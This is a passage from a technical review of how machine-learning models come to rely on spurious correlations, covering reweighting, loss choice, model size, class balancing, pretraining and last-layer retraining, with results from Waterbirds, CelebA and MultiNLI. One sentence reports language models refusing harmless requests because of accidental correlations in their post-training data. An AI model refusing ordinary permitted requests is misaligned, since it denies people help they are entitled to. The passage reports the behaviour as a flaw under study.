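Reweighting does not change this separator. Without the noise features, the model has only two weights and cannot fit every point, so reweighting affects the solution. The spurious cue becomes right on exactly half of the reweighted data, so its weight drops to zero and the model predicts from the core cue alone. Subsampling to 50 majority and 50 minority points has a similar effect, even with the noise features, because the spurious cue is wrong on half of the remaining points.

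| Model and training | Weight on core | Weight on spurious | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cues, ordinary | 0.69 | 1.47 | 100% | 5% |
| Two cues, reweighted | 0.69 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Cues and noise, ordinary or reweighted | 0.19 | 0.73 | 100% | 5% |
| Cues and noise, subsampled | 0.30 | 0 | 20% | 20% |

The table shows the same pattern as the size sweeps. Under ordinary training, even the model with two cues relies on the spurious one, and the noise features cause harm by cancelling the benefit of reweighting.

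In this example, the core cue gets the larger weight once it is right more often than the spurious cue, which happens when minority points make up more than 20% of the training set. Subsampling the majority group from 950 points to 190 would therefore be enough. Nobody knows where this threshold lies for real photographs, and cutting all groups to equal size avoids having to guess.

### Losses under which the weights still count

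The argument against reweighting depends on the exponential tail of the logistic loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replaced it with a loss that falls off as a power of the margin, such as $1/m^{\alpha}$. In that case

$$\frac{k}{m^{\alpha}} = \frac{1}{(m/k^{1/\alpha})^{\alpha}}$$

so a weight of $k$ divides the margin by a fixed factor instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Growing margins never make that factor negligible. For linear classifiers on separable data, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent approaches the direction that minimizes $\sum_i k_i/m_i^{\alpha}$ among weight vectors of length one, where $k_i$ is the weight on point $i$. Unlike the maximum-margin direction, it depends on the weights.

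They also analyze a case with no spurious feature and two classes, one $\tau$ times as common as the other. With $\alpha = 1$ and a weight of about $\tau^3$ on the rare class, the test error on balanced data goes to zero in a limit where the maximum-margin classifier still has an error of at least 1/8. The usual weight would be only $\tau$. The cube is needed because each rare point must have $\tau$ times as much influence on the classifier as a common one to make up for the smaller numbers, and in high dimensions this loss produces margins roughly proportional to the cube root of the weights. A tenfold imbalance therefore requires a weight of about a thousand.

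To test this on CelebA, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on 2% of the training set, which left 33 pictures in the smallest group. They trained every network to zero training error and ran each method ten times. Converted from accuracies, the worst-group errors were:

| Method | Worst-group error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (the usual loss), unweighted | 56.9% | 2.9 |
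| Cross-entropy, weighted | 56.9% | 2.9 |
| Power-law loss, weights raised to the power 2.5 | 46.7% | 1.5 |
| Cross-entropy with group DRO | 39.6% | 2.4 |
| Power-law loss with group DRO | 33.5% | 1.9 |
| Cross-entropy, groups subsampled | 27.9% | 8.6 |

The first two rows agree to the last digit, standard errors included, so one of them may be a copying error. But average accuracy on a balanced test set is also nearly the same, at 79.6% without weights and 79.3% with them. The linear prediction that weights stop mattering fits this network well.

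Changing the loss recovered about 10 points of worst-group error. Subsampling appears to have recovered far more, although its results varied widely between runs with only 33 pictures per group. Early stopping was also more effective than changing the loss. With cross-entropy and ordinary weights, it gave an average accuracy of 84.9% on the balanced test set, compared with 82.7% for the best power-law network trained to zero error without group DRO. So weights can still help when a network is trained to zero error, but getting them to work is harder than stopping training early.

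Group DRO improved the result by 17 points with the usual loss, even though the networks fit their training data perfectly. The argument about fixed weights does not strictly cover group DRO, which changes its weights during training. This gain still contrasts with the 2019 CelebA result, where group DRO made no difference at zero training error.

### Data on which every perfect fit fails

If the loss were the only obstacle, a better one might let large models fit all their data and ignore the spurious feature. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that on some data no loss can do this. They consider training data from two environments, such as two hospitals, in which each input is

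$$x = y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta\,\mu_s + \text{noise}$$

The perpendicular vectors $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the directions of the core and spurious features. The number $\theta$, between −1 and 1, sets the strength and sign of the correlation between the spurious feature and the label. It equals 1 in the first environment and has another value in the second. The learning algorithm is given each example's environment. Wald and colleagues measure robust error, the highest error over all possible values of $\theta$, including −1, where the spurious feature always points to the wrong label.

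A classifier has low robust error only if it is nearly perpendicular to $\mu_s$. In this model, several well-known invariance conditions reduce to the same requirement. One of them is equalized odds, a fairness criterion that requires equal error rates across groups for each label.

For suitable feature strengths and a high enough dimension, the theorem proves three facts about the same problem, each with a probability of at least 99%. First, some classifier separates the training data with a substantial margin. Second, some algorithm finds a classifier with robust error below any chosen target. Third, any algorithm that separates the data with more than a chosen margin, however small, has a robust error of at least 1/2. The ideal classifier, $\mu_c$, also separates the training data, but no algorithm can reliably distinguish it from the other classifiers that do.

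The proof shows why. In such a high-dimensional space, any part of the classifier that is not a combination of training examples has almost no overlap with $\mu_c$ or $\mu_s$, so the classifier is in effect a weighted sum of training examples. To classify the first environment's examples correctly with a margin, the sum must give them substantial weight, and each one adds some $\mu_s$ to the classifier. When the classifier's share of $\mu_s$ is at least as large as its share of $\mu_c$, the spurious part cancels or outweighs the core part at $\theta = -1$, and the classifier does no better than chance.

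The result is strongest when the second environment has few examples, like a minority group. It still holds with balanced environments if $\theta$ is close to zero in the second one and the core signal is sufficiently weaker than the spurious one. It covers any loss and any choice of weights, including the power-law losses, if the trained classifier separates all the data. It does not apply to subsampling, because a model trained on a subset does not have to fit the discarded examples. The proof covers only linear classifiers, and it shows only that such data exist, not that photographs resemble them.

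Wald and colleagues avoid the problem by training in two stages. They split the data in half and use the first half to train one linear classifier per environment, $w_1$ and $w_2$. They then use the second half to choose two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, so that the combined classifier $v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2$ gives positive examples the same average score in both environments. With unlimited data, this constraint forces $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 = 0$, so the spurious parts cancel. If $\theta$ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, the solution is $w_2 - 0.5\,w_1$, which removes the spurious component and keeps half of the core signal. The first-stage classifiers may fit their data perfectly, but the second stage cannot memorize anything because it adjusts only two numbers.

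In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, five existing methods for removing spurious features, including group DRO, beat ordinary training when the dimension was low. Their advantage faded as the dimension grew and they began to fit the training data perfectly, while the two-stage method remained robust. On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues used random features on top of a frozen ResNet-18 and added a penalty for unequal false-negative rates on the two backgrounds. For a single classifier, the penalty stopped working at around 1,000 features, where training error reached zero. In the two-stage version, it reduced the gap at all sizes, though only modestly, by an average of 20%.

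### Wide models that behave as if penalized

The results so far concern classification, mostly with methods that know the groups. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study ordinary training on a squared loss, with no group information. To measure reliance on the spurious feature they replace the core part of an input with an independent draw, $\tilde{x}_{\mathrm{core}}$, and compute how the model's output varies with the original label:

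$$\mathcal{C} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}_{\mathrm{core}}, x_{\mathrm{spu}}),\ y\big)$$

Suppose we take a picture of a boat on blue water and replace the boat with a randomly chosen object. If the model still tends to predict "boat", the background must be responsible. A model that ignores the spurious feature has $\mathcal{C} = 0$.

They begin with linear regression, where the label is a linear function of the core features plus random noise. Least squares without a penalty recovers the true weights plus an error that comes only from the label noise. The true weights on the spurious features are zero, so $\mathcal{C}$ is zero on average, and with far more examples than features it is close to zero in almost every sample.

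Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on squared weights, behaves differently. One weight of 1 adds 1 to the squared norm, while two weights of 0.5 add only 0.5 together, so the penalty favours spreading weight over correlated features. For a single core and a single spurious feature, each with variance 1, and with correlation $\rho$ between them, their formula reduces in the limit of unlimited data to

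$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{\rho^2 \lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2 - \rho^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. At $\rho = 0.9$, $\mathcal{C}$ is 0 without a penalty, 0.20 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.07 at $\lambda = 10$, where the penalty has shrunk all the weights. Bombari and Mondelli prove, given enough data and uncorrelated core features, that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and rising. Tuning for average performance thus selects some reliance on the spurious feature.

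They then turn to a random-features model with $p$ features, of the same general kind as the Waterbirds model in the 2020 study. When $p$ is much larger than the number of examples $n$, its predictions approach those of ridge regression on the raw inputs, with the penalty

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{p}\right)$$

Here $2d$ is the number of inputs, $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of the model's activation function, and $\tilde{\mu}$ measures the nonlinear part. The first term in the brackets remains even when the actual penalty $\lambda$ is zero, so $\mathcal{C}$ is positive in the wide model.

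The extra penalty comes from the same source as memorization in Sagawa and colleagues' linear model. In a very wide model, the nonlinear part of the features makes each example more similar to itself without making it more similar to any other, just as a private noise vector would. The minimum-norm separator in the worked example is also exactly a ridge regression of the label on the two cues, with a penalty of 0.1. Removing that penalty would still leave a weight of 0.81 on the spurious cue and only 0.16 on the core cue, because the core cue is wrong a fifth of the time and the spurious cue adds information about the label. Bombari and Mondelli get zero reliance without a penalty because they assume that the spurious features add no information about the label once the core features are known.

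Their experiments fit the formula. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, the common activation function tanh gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and a clearly positive $\mathcal{C}$. A nearly linear activation gave a penalty of about 0.005 and a $\mathcal{C}$ close to zero. In pictures of boats and trucks, processing the backgrounds so that a few dominant patterns no longer accounted for most of the variation also lowered $\mathcal{C}$. This supports the idea that simple backgrounds are easier to learn.

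The theorem compares wide nonlinear models with plain linear regression. It does not describe what happens as a model grows past the interpolation threshold, so it does not prove that adding parameters increases reliance. The number of features $p$ does not appear in that first term, so once a model is very wide, making it wider changes little. More data per input dimension lowers the extra penalty.

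### How far this reaches networks that learn their features

All of these proofs keep the features fixed and train only a linear layer on top. They apply most directly to the Waterbirds sweep, which used logistic regression on frozen features, and less directly to the CelebA networks, which learned their own features.

Some of the conclusions do carry over. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that extends the result about weights to multilayer networks under certain separability assumptions, and their own ResNet-50 behaved consistently with that result. In Bombari and Mondelli's experiments, a two-layer network trained on coloured digits and on boats and trucks kept a clearly positive $\mathcal{C}$ with almost no penalty, as the wide random-features model did but linear regression did not.

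The minimum-norm argument is harder to apply to other models because the norm that training minimizes can depend on the architecture and the starting weights. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) tests predictions about minimum-norm solutions in diagonal linear networks, where each effective weight is a product of trainable numbers, and notes that the bias of training in these networks depends on the initialization. A different norm would change how much each memorized point adds to the total. The linear models also all leave out pretraining, which gives a network useful features from the start, so fitting the core feature may require less change to its weights than it would from scratch.

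Networks can also come to rely on a spurious feature without memorizing anything. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a two-layer network that trains both layers on a fresh batch of examples at every step, so it has no fixed training set to memorize. The label depends on whether two of the inputs, each 1 or −1, differ (the XOR function), so neither input predicts the label alone. A third input, the spurious feature, matches the label in all but a small share of cases, and the remaining inputs are random.

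The network learns the third input first because a single input is a much simpler pattern than a combination of two. Its weight on that input grows exponentially, and soon the majority examples have large margins. Each example's influence on training shrinks as its margin grows, so the majority examples stop driving the network to learn XOR. If the minority share shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this happens even with enough examples to learn XOR if the spurious input were absent.

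With a fixed minority share, the outcome can be better. Errors on the minority eventually push the spurious weight back down, and in simulations with 100 inputs, some neurons then picked up the XOR pattern. When the minority share was large enough, the network classified both groups correctly, although other neurons kept the spurious feature. In a simplified calculation for a single neuron, once the spurious signal has levelled off, the core signal grows less than a quarter as fast with a minority share of 1% as with 10%. Stopping training early could therefore leave the network without a core feature it would have learned later, whereas the usual advice for reweighted training on a fixed dataset is to stop early.

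LaBonte and Muthukumar did not study reweighting, but their setting suggests that it should work when training examples never repeat. Giving the groups equal weight would remove the correlation between the third input and the label from the average gradient, and the network could not lower its loss on the heavily weighted examples by memorizing them. Rare groups would still make the gradients noisy, so training might need very large batches.

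## Larger networks under ordinary training and class balancing

Most datasets lack the group labels that reweighting needs, so Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied model size under ordinary training in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. In their experiments, larger networks did about as well as small ones on the worst group, and larger pretrained networks sometimes did better.

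### Depth and width without group labels

Pham and colleagues enlarged networks by increasing their depth or width. To study depth in image models, they compared ResNets of 18, 34, 101 and 152 layers, and four sizes of VGG, an older family of image networks. To study width, they compared narrower and wider versions of ResNet-18 and of MobileNet, a family designed for small devices such as phones. They also varied the depth and width of BERT, a language model. They trained the ResNet and BERT models both from pretrained weights and from scratch, and continued until training accuracy was at or near 100%.

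The four tasks were Waterbirds, CelebA hair colour, a second CelebA task with lipstick as the label and earrings as the spurious feature, and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, because 76% of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions. The smallest group, pairs whose second sentence is implied and contains a negation word, has about 1,500 of more than 205,000 pairs.

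| Task | Larger pretrained networks | Larger networks trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst-group error fell | No clear change |
| CelebA, hair colour | No clear change | No clear change |
| CelebA, lipstick | No clear change | No clear change |
| MultiNLI | Worst-group error fell | No clear change |

Pham and colleagues quantify only one of these trends. They write that a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error on Waterbirds "approximately 18.39%" lower than a pretrained ResNet-18. They do not say whether this means percentage points or a fraction of the smaller network's error, and they show the individual errors only in a graph. Elsewhere they report an error of 60.5% on Waterbirds under ordinary training, without naming the network. If that network was the ResNet-18, the error fell by either 18 points or about 11, and the ResNet-152 still misclassified more than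 40% of its worst group.

Group labels helped far more than size did. Group DRO reached a worst-group error of about 15% on Waterbirds in 2019, and Pham and colleagues recommend it wherever group labels exist. They used the same learning rate for every network in a series, so some of the differences between sizes could arise because that rate suited some sizes better than others.

### Why this is compatible with the 2020 result

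In the 2020 width sweeps, reweighting helped small models, but the benefit disappeared as the models grew. Ordinary training doesn't give small models this benefit, so making them larger can't remove it. When Sagawa and colleagues trained without reweighting, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA at every width and around 44% on Waterbirds.

Pham and colleagues ran the same kind of random-features sweep on Waterbirds, with ordinary training. Worst-group error fell at first as they added features, then stayed around 50% beyond 1,000 features. So in similar set-ups, both papers found that large models do badly on the worst group. Pham and colleagues' new result is that size can help when the network is pretrained and training updates all of its layers.

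### What class balancing changes

LaBonte and colleagues argued in 2024 that these results might be too pessimistic, because Pham and colleagues had not balanced the classes. LaBonte and colleagues compared three ways of balancing them. The first discards examples of the common class until both classes are the same size. The second keeps every example but draws the rare class more often, so each batch is balanced on average. The third multiplies the loss on the rare class by the ratio of the class sizes, which is 3.3 for Waterbirds and 5.7 for CelebA.

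Class balancing does not change the mix of groups within a class. In CelebA, the odds that a woman is blond are about 15 times the odds that a man is, both before and after balancing. Balancing removes only the general bias towards predicting "not blond". This still helps blond men, because that bias and the gender cue both push the model towards the wrong answer for them.

The effect of discarding follows from the group sizes. The expected numbers are:

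| Dataset | Group | Before | After discarding | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1,057 | 73.0% | 47.5% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 56 | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 56 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 22.0% | 47.5% |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 12,550 | 44.0% | 25.9% |
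| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 11,717 | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 22,880 | 14.1% | 47.1% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 1,387 | 0.9% | 2.9% |

The only rare group in CelebA, blond men, belongs to the rarer class, so discarding examples to balance the classes removes none of its 1,387 pictures. The ratio of non-blond to blond men falls from 48:1 to about 8:1, and the two non-blond groups still have more than 11,000 pictures each.

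In Waterbirds, one of the rare groups, landbirds on water, belongs to the common class. Discarding landbirds at random to balance the classes removes about 128 of the 184 pictures in this group. That leaves 112 pictures whose background contradicts the label, down from 240. The background still predicts the label for 95% of the remaining pictures. Discarding therefore reduces the number of exceptions but leaves the background just as reliable a cue, which would explain why it lowered worst-group accuracy there.

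### Why repeating and upweighting collapse

Drawing the rare class more often and upweighting it both keep all the data, but on CelebA their early gains had disappeared by the end of training. Both methods also collapsed on CivilComments, where a model must classify online comments as toxic or not. The spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a gender, race, religion or sexual orientation. Comments that mention one are toxic 16% of the time, compared with 8% for the rest.

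LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network overfits the rare group within the rare class. This is plausible given their training schedule. They trained on CelebA for 20 epochs, and if each epoch has as many draws as the dataset has pictures, the network trains on each picture of a blond man about 67 times and each picture of a non-blond person about 12 times. A network large enough to memorize the 1,387 pictures of blond men would have many chances to do so. Upweighting uses each of these pictures less often but gives it more weight each time.

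The collapse also fits the argument about margins in linear models, where weighting the examples stops mattering late in training. LaBonte and colleagues did not test either explanation directly, but they found that well-timed early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse. That may be why Idrissi and colleagues, who used group labels to choose when to stop training, saw little collapse on real datasets.

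On Waterbirds, where the classes are less unequal, repeating the rare class worked well, with a worst-group accuracy of 79.9%. LaBonte and colleagues raised this slightly, to 81.1%, by combining two methods. They discarded landbirds until these outnumbered waterbirds two to one, then sampled waterbirds more often to balance the classes. This keeps about 111 landbirds on water, twice as many as full discarding, and repeats each waterbird less often than repetition alone would. The same approach with a three-to-one ratio was best on CivilComments, at 77.6%. On CelebA, full discarding was still best, at 74.1%.

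Choosing among these methods does not necessarily require group labels. When LaBonte and colleagues chose by accuracy on the worse of the two classes, they picked the same method on all three datasets as when they chose by worst-group accuracy.

LaBonte and colleagues measured how far each group's features in the network's second-to-last layer spread along their main direction of variation. Even with balanced classes, the minority group within a class was almost always more spread out than the majority group. A more spread-out group may be harder to keep on the correct side of a decision boundary, but this is only a correlation, and the most spread-out group did not always have the lowest accuracy.

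### Model size with balanced classes

LaBonte and colleagues then varied model size, using pretrained image networks and BERT models with between 3.4 million and just over 100 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gain was up to 12 points among models that fit every training example, and up to 40 among models that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing model size made little difference or lowered worst-group accuracy, most severely on CivilComments.

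Worst-group accuracy did not consistently change direction at the interpolation threshold. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it kept rising well past the threshold, while on CivilComments it fell slightly. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already equal in size, even the largest BERT never fit all the training pairs, and worst-group accuracy rose strongly with model size.

The 40-point figure probably overstates how much size reduces reliance on spurious features, because average accuracy also rose with size under every method. A model that is bad at judging whether one sentence implies another will do badly on pairs with a negation even if it doesn't use the word "never" as a shortcut.

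LaBonte and colleagues also repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, increasing network size now helped much more, whether they trained the whole network or only the last layer. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but left the trend flat. ConvNeXt-V2, a newer family of networks, improved with size on CelebA, so the flat trend there partly depends on architecture or pretraining.

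These results look like the reverse of the 2020 sweeps, in which increasing model size did harm despite a balanced loss. But Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups, which can make the spurious feature useless to a small model. Class balancing leaves the feature informative, so a small model benefits less from it than from group balancing and has less of that benefit to lose as it grows. The starting points also differed, because all of LaBonte and colleagues' networks were pretrained, and a larger pretrained network usually starts with better features. Their sweep therefore does not establish whether class balancing would have made size helpful in networks trained from scratch.

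### Why pretraining helps

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) provides the best evidence on what pretraining contributes. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues fine-tuned language models on two tasks, each with a spurious feature based on shared words, and tested them on examples where that feature is misleading.

The first task was MultiNLI, this time with word overlap as the spurious feature instead of negation words. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the first usually implies the second. The test set, HANS, includes exceptions. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists." The second task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Questions made of the same words usually do, but the test set, PAWS,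 has pairs in which swapping two words changes the meaning.

| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | Quora accuracy | PAWS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, from scratch | None | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base, 110 million parameters | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large, 340 million parameters | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
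| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, so the table separates the effect of size from the effect of more pretraining text fairly well. On HANS, moving from the base to the large model added 9 points for BERT and 3 for RoBERTa. Ten times as much pretraining text added 12 points at the base size and 6 at the large size. On PAWS, neither a larger model nor more pretraining text made much difference.

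Tu and colleagues found that the pretrained models were learning from counterexamples in the training data, rather than overcoming the cue through their knowledge of language alone. In 727 MultiNLI training pairs, fewer than one in 500, the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it.

To test this, Tu and colleagues ranked the pairs without an implication by how many words the two sentences shared, and removed those with the most overlap first. HANS accuracy fell steadily. Once the removals reached 6.4%, most pretrained models were close to chance, like the model trained from scratch. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop. RoBERTa-large was slightly more robust than the rest, which suggests that a larger model with more pretraining needs somewhat fewer counterexamples.

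They ran a more precise version of the test on the Quora task. Training BERT-base on several related datasets at once had raised PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 counterexamples from the Quora data, about 0.06% of the training set, cut PAWS accuracy to 38.2%, while removing 228 random examples cut it only to 44.3%. Most of the gain from the extra datasets therefore depended on those 228 counterexamples.

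The number of counterexamples a model needs also depends on how hard the pattern is. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on examples from each test set, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, which is built from a handful of sentence templates. On PAWS, accuracy rose slowly and only approached 90% after almost 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are on average more than twice as long as those in HANS and have more complex grammar. The Quora data has only 247 counterexamples of this kind, which is probably too few.

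This may explain why Pham and colleagues' pretrained networks differed from those trained from scratch. A pretrained network already represents much of what distinguishes the exceptions, so a small adjustment can fit many of them at once and generalize to new examples. A network trained from scratch would have to learn those features from the exceptions themselves, and memorizing the exceptions may be easier. A larger pretrained network probably starts with more of the useful features. But Tu and colleagues did not examine their models' internal representations, and they left open why pretrained models do not overfit the exceptions.

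Their results also complicate the advice to stop training early. Accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on counterexamples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. They used ordinary training, in which rare examples have little influence until the network has fitted the common ones. Early stopping also made ordinary training much worse on Waterbirds in 2019 experiments. Early stopping helps when the loss favours the rare groups from the start, because the network can then learn from them before it memorizes them.

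Tu and colleagues concluded that pretrained models do not extrapolate to patterns missing from the training data. Results from a later experiment on models that accept both images and text are slightly more hopeful. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of many different spurious correlations, then testing them on kinds that were absent from fine-tuning. The more such examples the fine-tuning set contained, the better both models did on the new kinds. But their accuracy on ordinary examples fell, possibly because they had been using the spurious cues to answer those correctly.

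### Size comparisons since 2025

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. It tested 194 public CLIP-like image models, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, on zero-shot classification, which involves no fine-tuning. The tests included CelebA hair colour and UrbanCars, in which city and country cars are pasted onto city or country backgrounds next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The background and the object are both spurious features, so combining them with the two car types gives eight groups.

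Across all the models, parameter count had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy, 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Larger models are often trained on more data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons, but its worst-group accuracy was lower on average, by 0.56 points on CelebA (about one more misclassified blond man in the test set) and by 4.22 points on UrbanCars.

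The UrbanCars average combines very different results from different model families. In the nine pairs from Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2 families, the larger model did worse by an average of 15 points, and one SigLIP 2 model fell from 82.4% to 34.4% between its base and large sizes. In the other 17 pairs, the larger model did better by about 1.5 points. Many of the 26 comparisons also share a model, because they are all the possible pairs within 11 sets of models. These results are good evidence that increasing model size doesn't reliably reduce reliance on spurious correlations, but only weak evidence that it generally makes the problem worse.

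Sarridis and colleagues also divided the UrbanCars pictures by whether the two cues agreed with the label. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both agreed and 0.16 when both were misleading, so larger models improved mainly where the cues matched the label. None of the models had trained on UrbanCars, so memorizing its exceptions, the mechanism behind the 2020 result, cannot explain the difference.

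Results for language models are mixed too. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contain a spurious feature. On one instruction-following task at the 90% level, accuracy varied more with the training method than with size:

| Training method | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
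|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.8% | 33.4% | 31.4% |
| DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 35.8% | 37.2% | 38.2% |
| KTO, which learns from answers marked good or bad | 45.0% | 33.0% | 41.6% |

Size helped more consistently in a test of models that answer questions from retrieved documents. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) covers Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and five kinds of document changes that should not affect the answer. Larger models were generally less sensitive to these changes, but even the largest remained somewhat sensitive.

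Researchers usually plant the spurious features in such experiments. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, looked for ones that developers had introduced by accident. For instance, if the coding examples in a training set are unusually formal, a model may learn to answer formal questions with code. The team found misplaced behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or answering with unneeded code, in every model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. In Tülu 3, a language model with public training data, they traced many of the failures to specific causes in that data, often an unnoticed correlation.

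## What the memorizing networks have learned

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may never have learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds, or it may have learned the difference but still give the background more weight. The minimum-norm proofs cannot distinguish these possibilities because they assume the core feature is given as an input and cover only the weight placed on it. In a deep network, the earlier layers have to extract the core feature from the pixels before the last layer can weigh it against the background.

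### Birds without backgrounds

In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this by removing the background. They used ordinary training to fine-tune an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds, then measured worst-group accuracy on the usual composite images and on birds against plain grey.

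| Training pictures | Usual test pictures | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the label in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the label in 95% (the standard dataset) | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the label in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When every bird in the training set appeared on its matching background, relying on the bird had no advantage over relying on the background. The network trained on this set misclassified more than 60% of its worst group, yet it classified birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained only on such images. It had learned features for recognizing the birds, but the background outweighed them in its predictions.

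The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned any link between scenery and label. It still did about as badly on the composites as the standard network. Some errors on Waterbirds may therefore come from cluttered or unfamiliar scenery rather than a learned correlation.

ImageNet pretraining could have supplied the bird features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a smaller network, a ResNet-20, without pretraining. The spurious feature was a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half of each picture. The bottom half, which determined the label, showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top digit matched the label in every training picture, the network used only that digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

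They then fitted a logistic regression to the outputs of the network's last convolutional layer, using pictures in which the top digit was unrelated to the label. This recovered the core feature with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but for the cars and trucks it did so only when the top digit matched the label in 99% of the training pictures instead of all of them. So a network can fail to learn the core feature, at least when the cue predicts the label perfectly and the core feature is much harder to learn.

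### Refitting the last layer

The same idea gives a method for repairing a trained network, which Kirichenko and colleagues call Deep Feature Reweighting, or DFR. It has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on the skewed training set with ordinary training. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others, which turn each picture into a list of features.
3. Take a held-out set with group labels, keep everything in its smallest group, and draw equally many examples from each of the others.
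4. Fit a logistic regression from the frozen features to the labels, and use it as the new last layer.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the weights.

As with subsampling, the background no longer predicts the label in the balanced set. But the set is small compared with the number of features, so the new layer could memorize it. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore penalize the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. They choose the strength of the penalty using half of the held-out data.

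| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 69.9% |

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer, roughly matched group DRO, which trains the whole network and needs a group label for every training example. DFR has one advantage in this comparison because it trains on held-out examples that group DRO uses only for tuning.

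### Correcting models of different sizes

If the fault lies in the last layer, a larger model might do worse on minority groups despite having better features. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, tested this with two corrections applied after ordinary training. One was to refit the last layer after removing many of the common groups' examples from the data.

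The other correction changes only the decision threshold. Menon and colleagues found that a network's output scores were shifted by a consistent amount from group to group. Suppose a score above 0 means "waterbird", and on land backgrounds waterbirds score −1 on average and landbirds −7. The usual threshold then misses most waterbirds on land, while a threshold of −4 separates the two well. Each background gets its own threshold, chosen on a validation set. The drawback is that someone has to identify the background of every new picture to know which threshold to apply.

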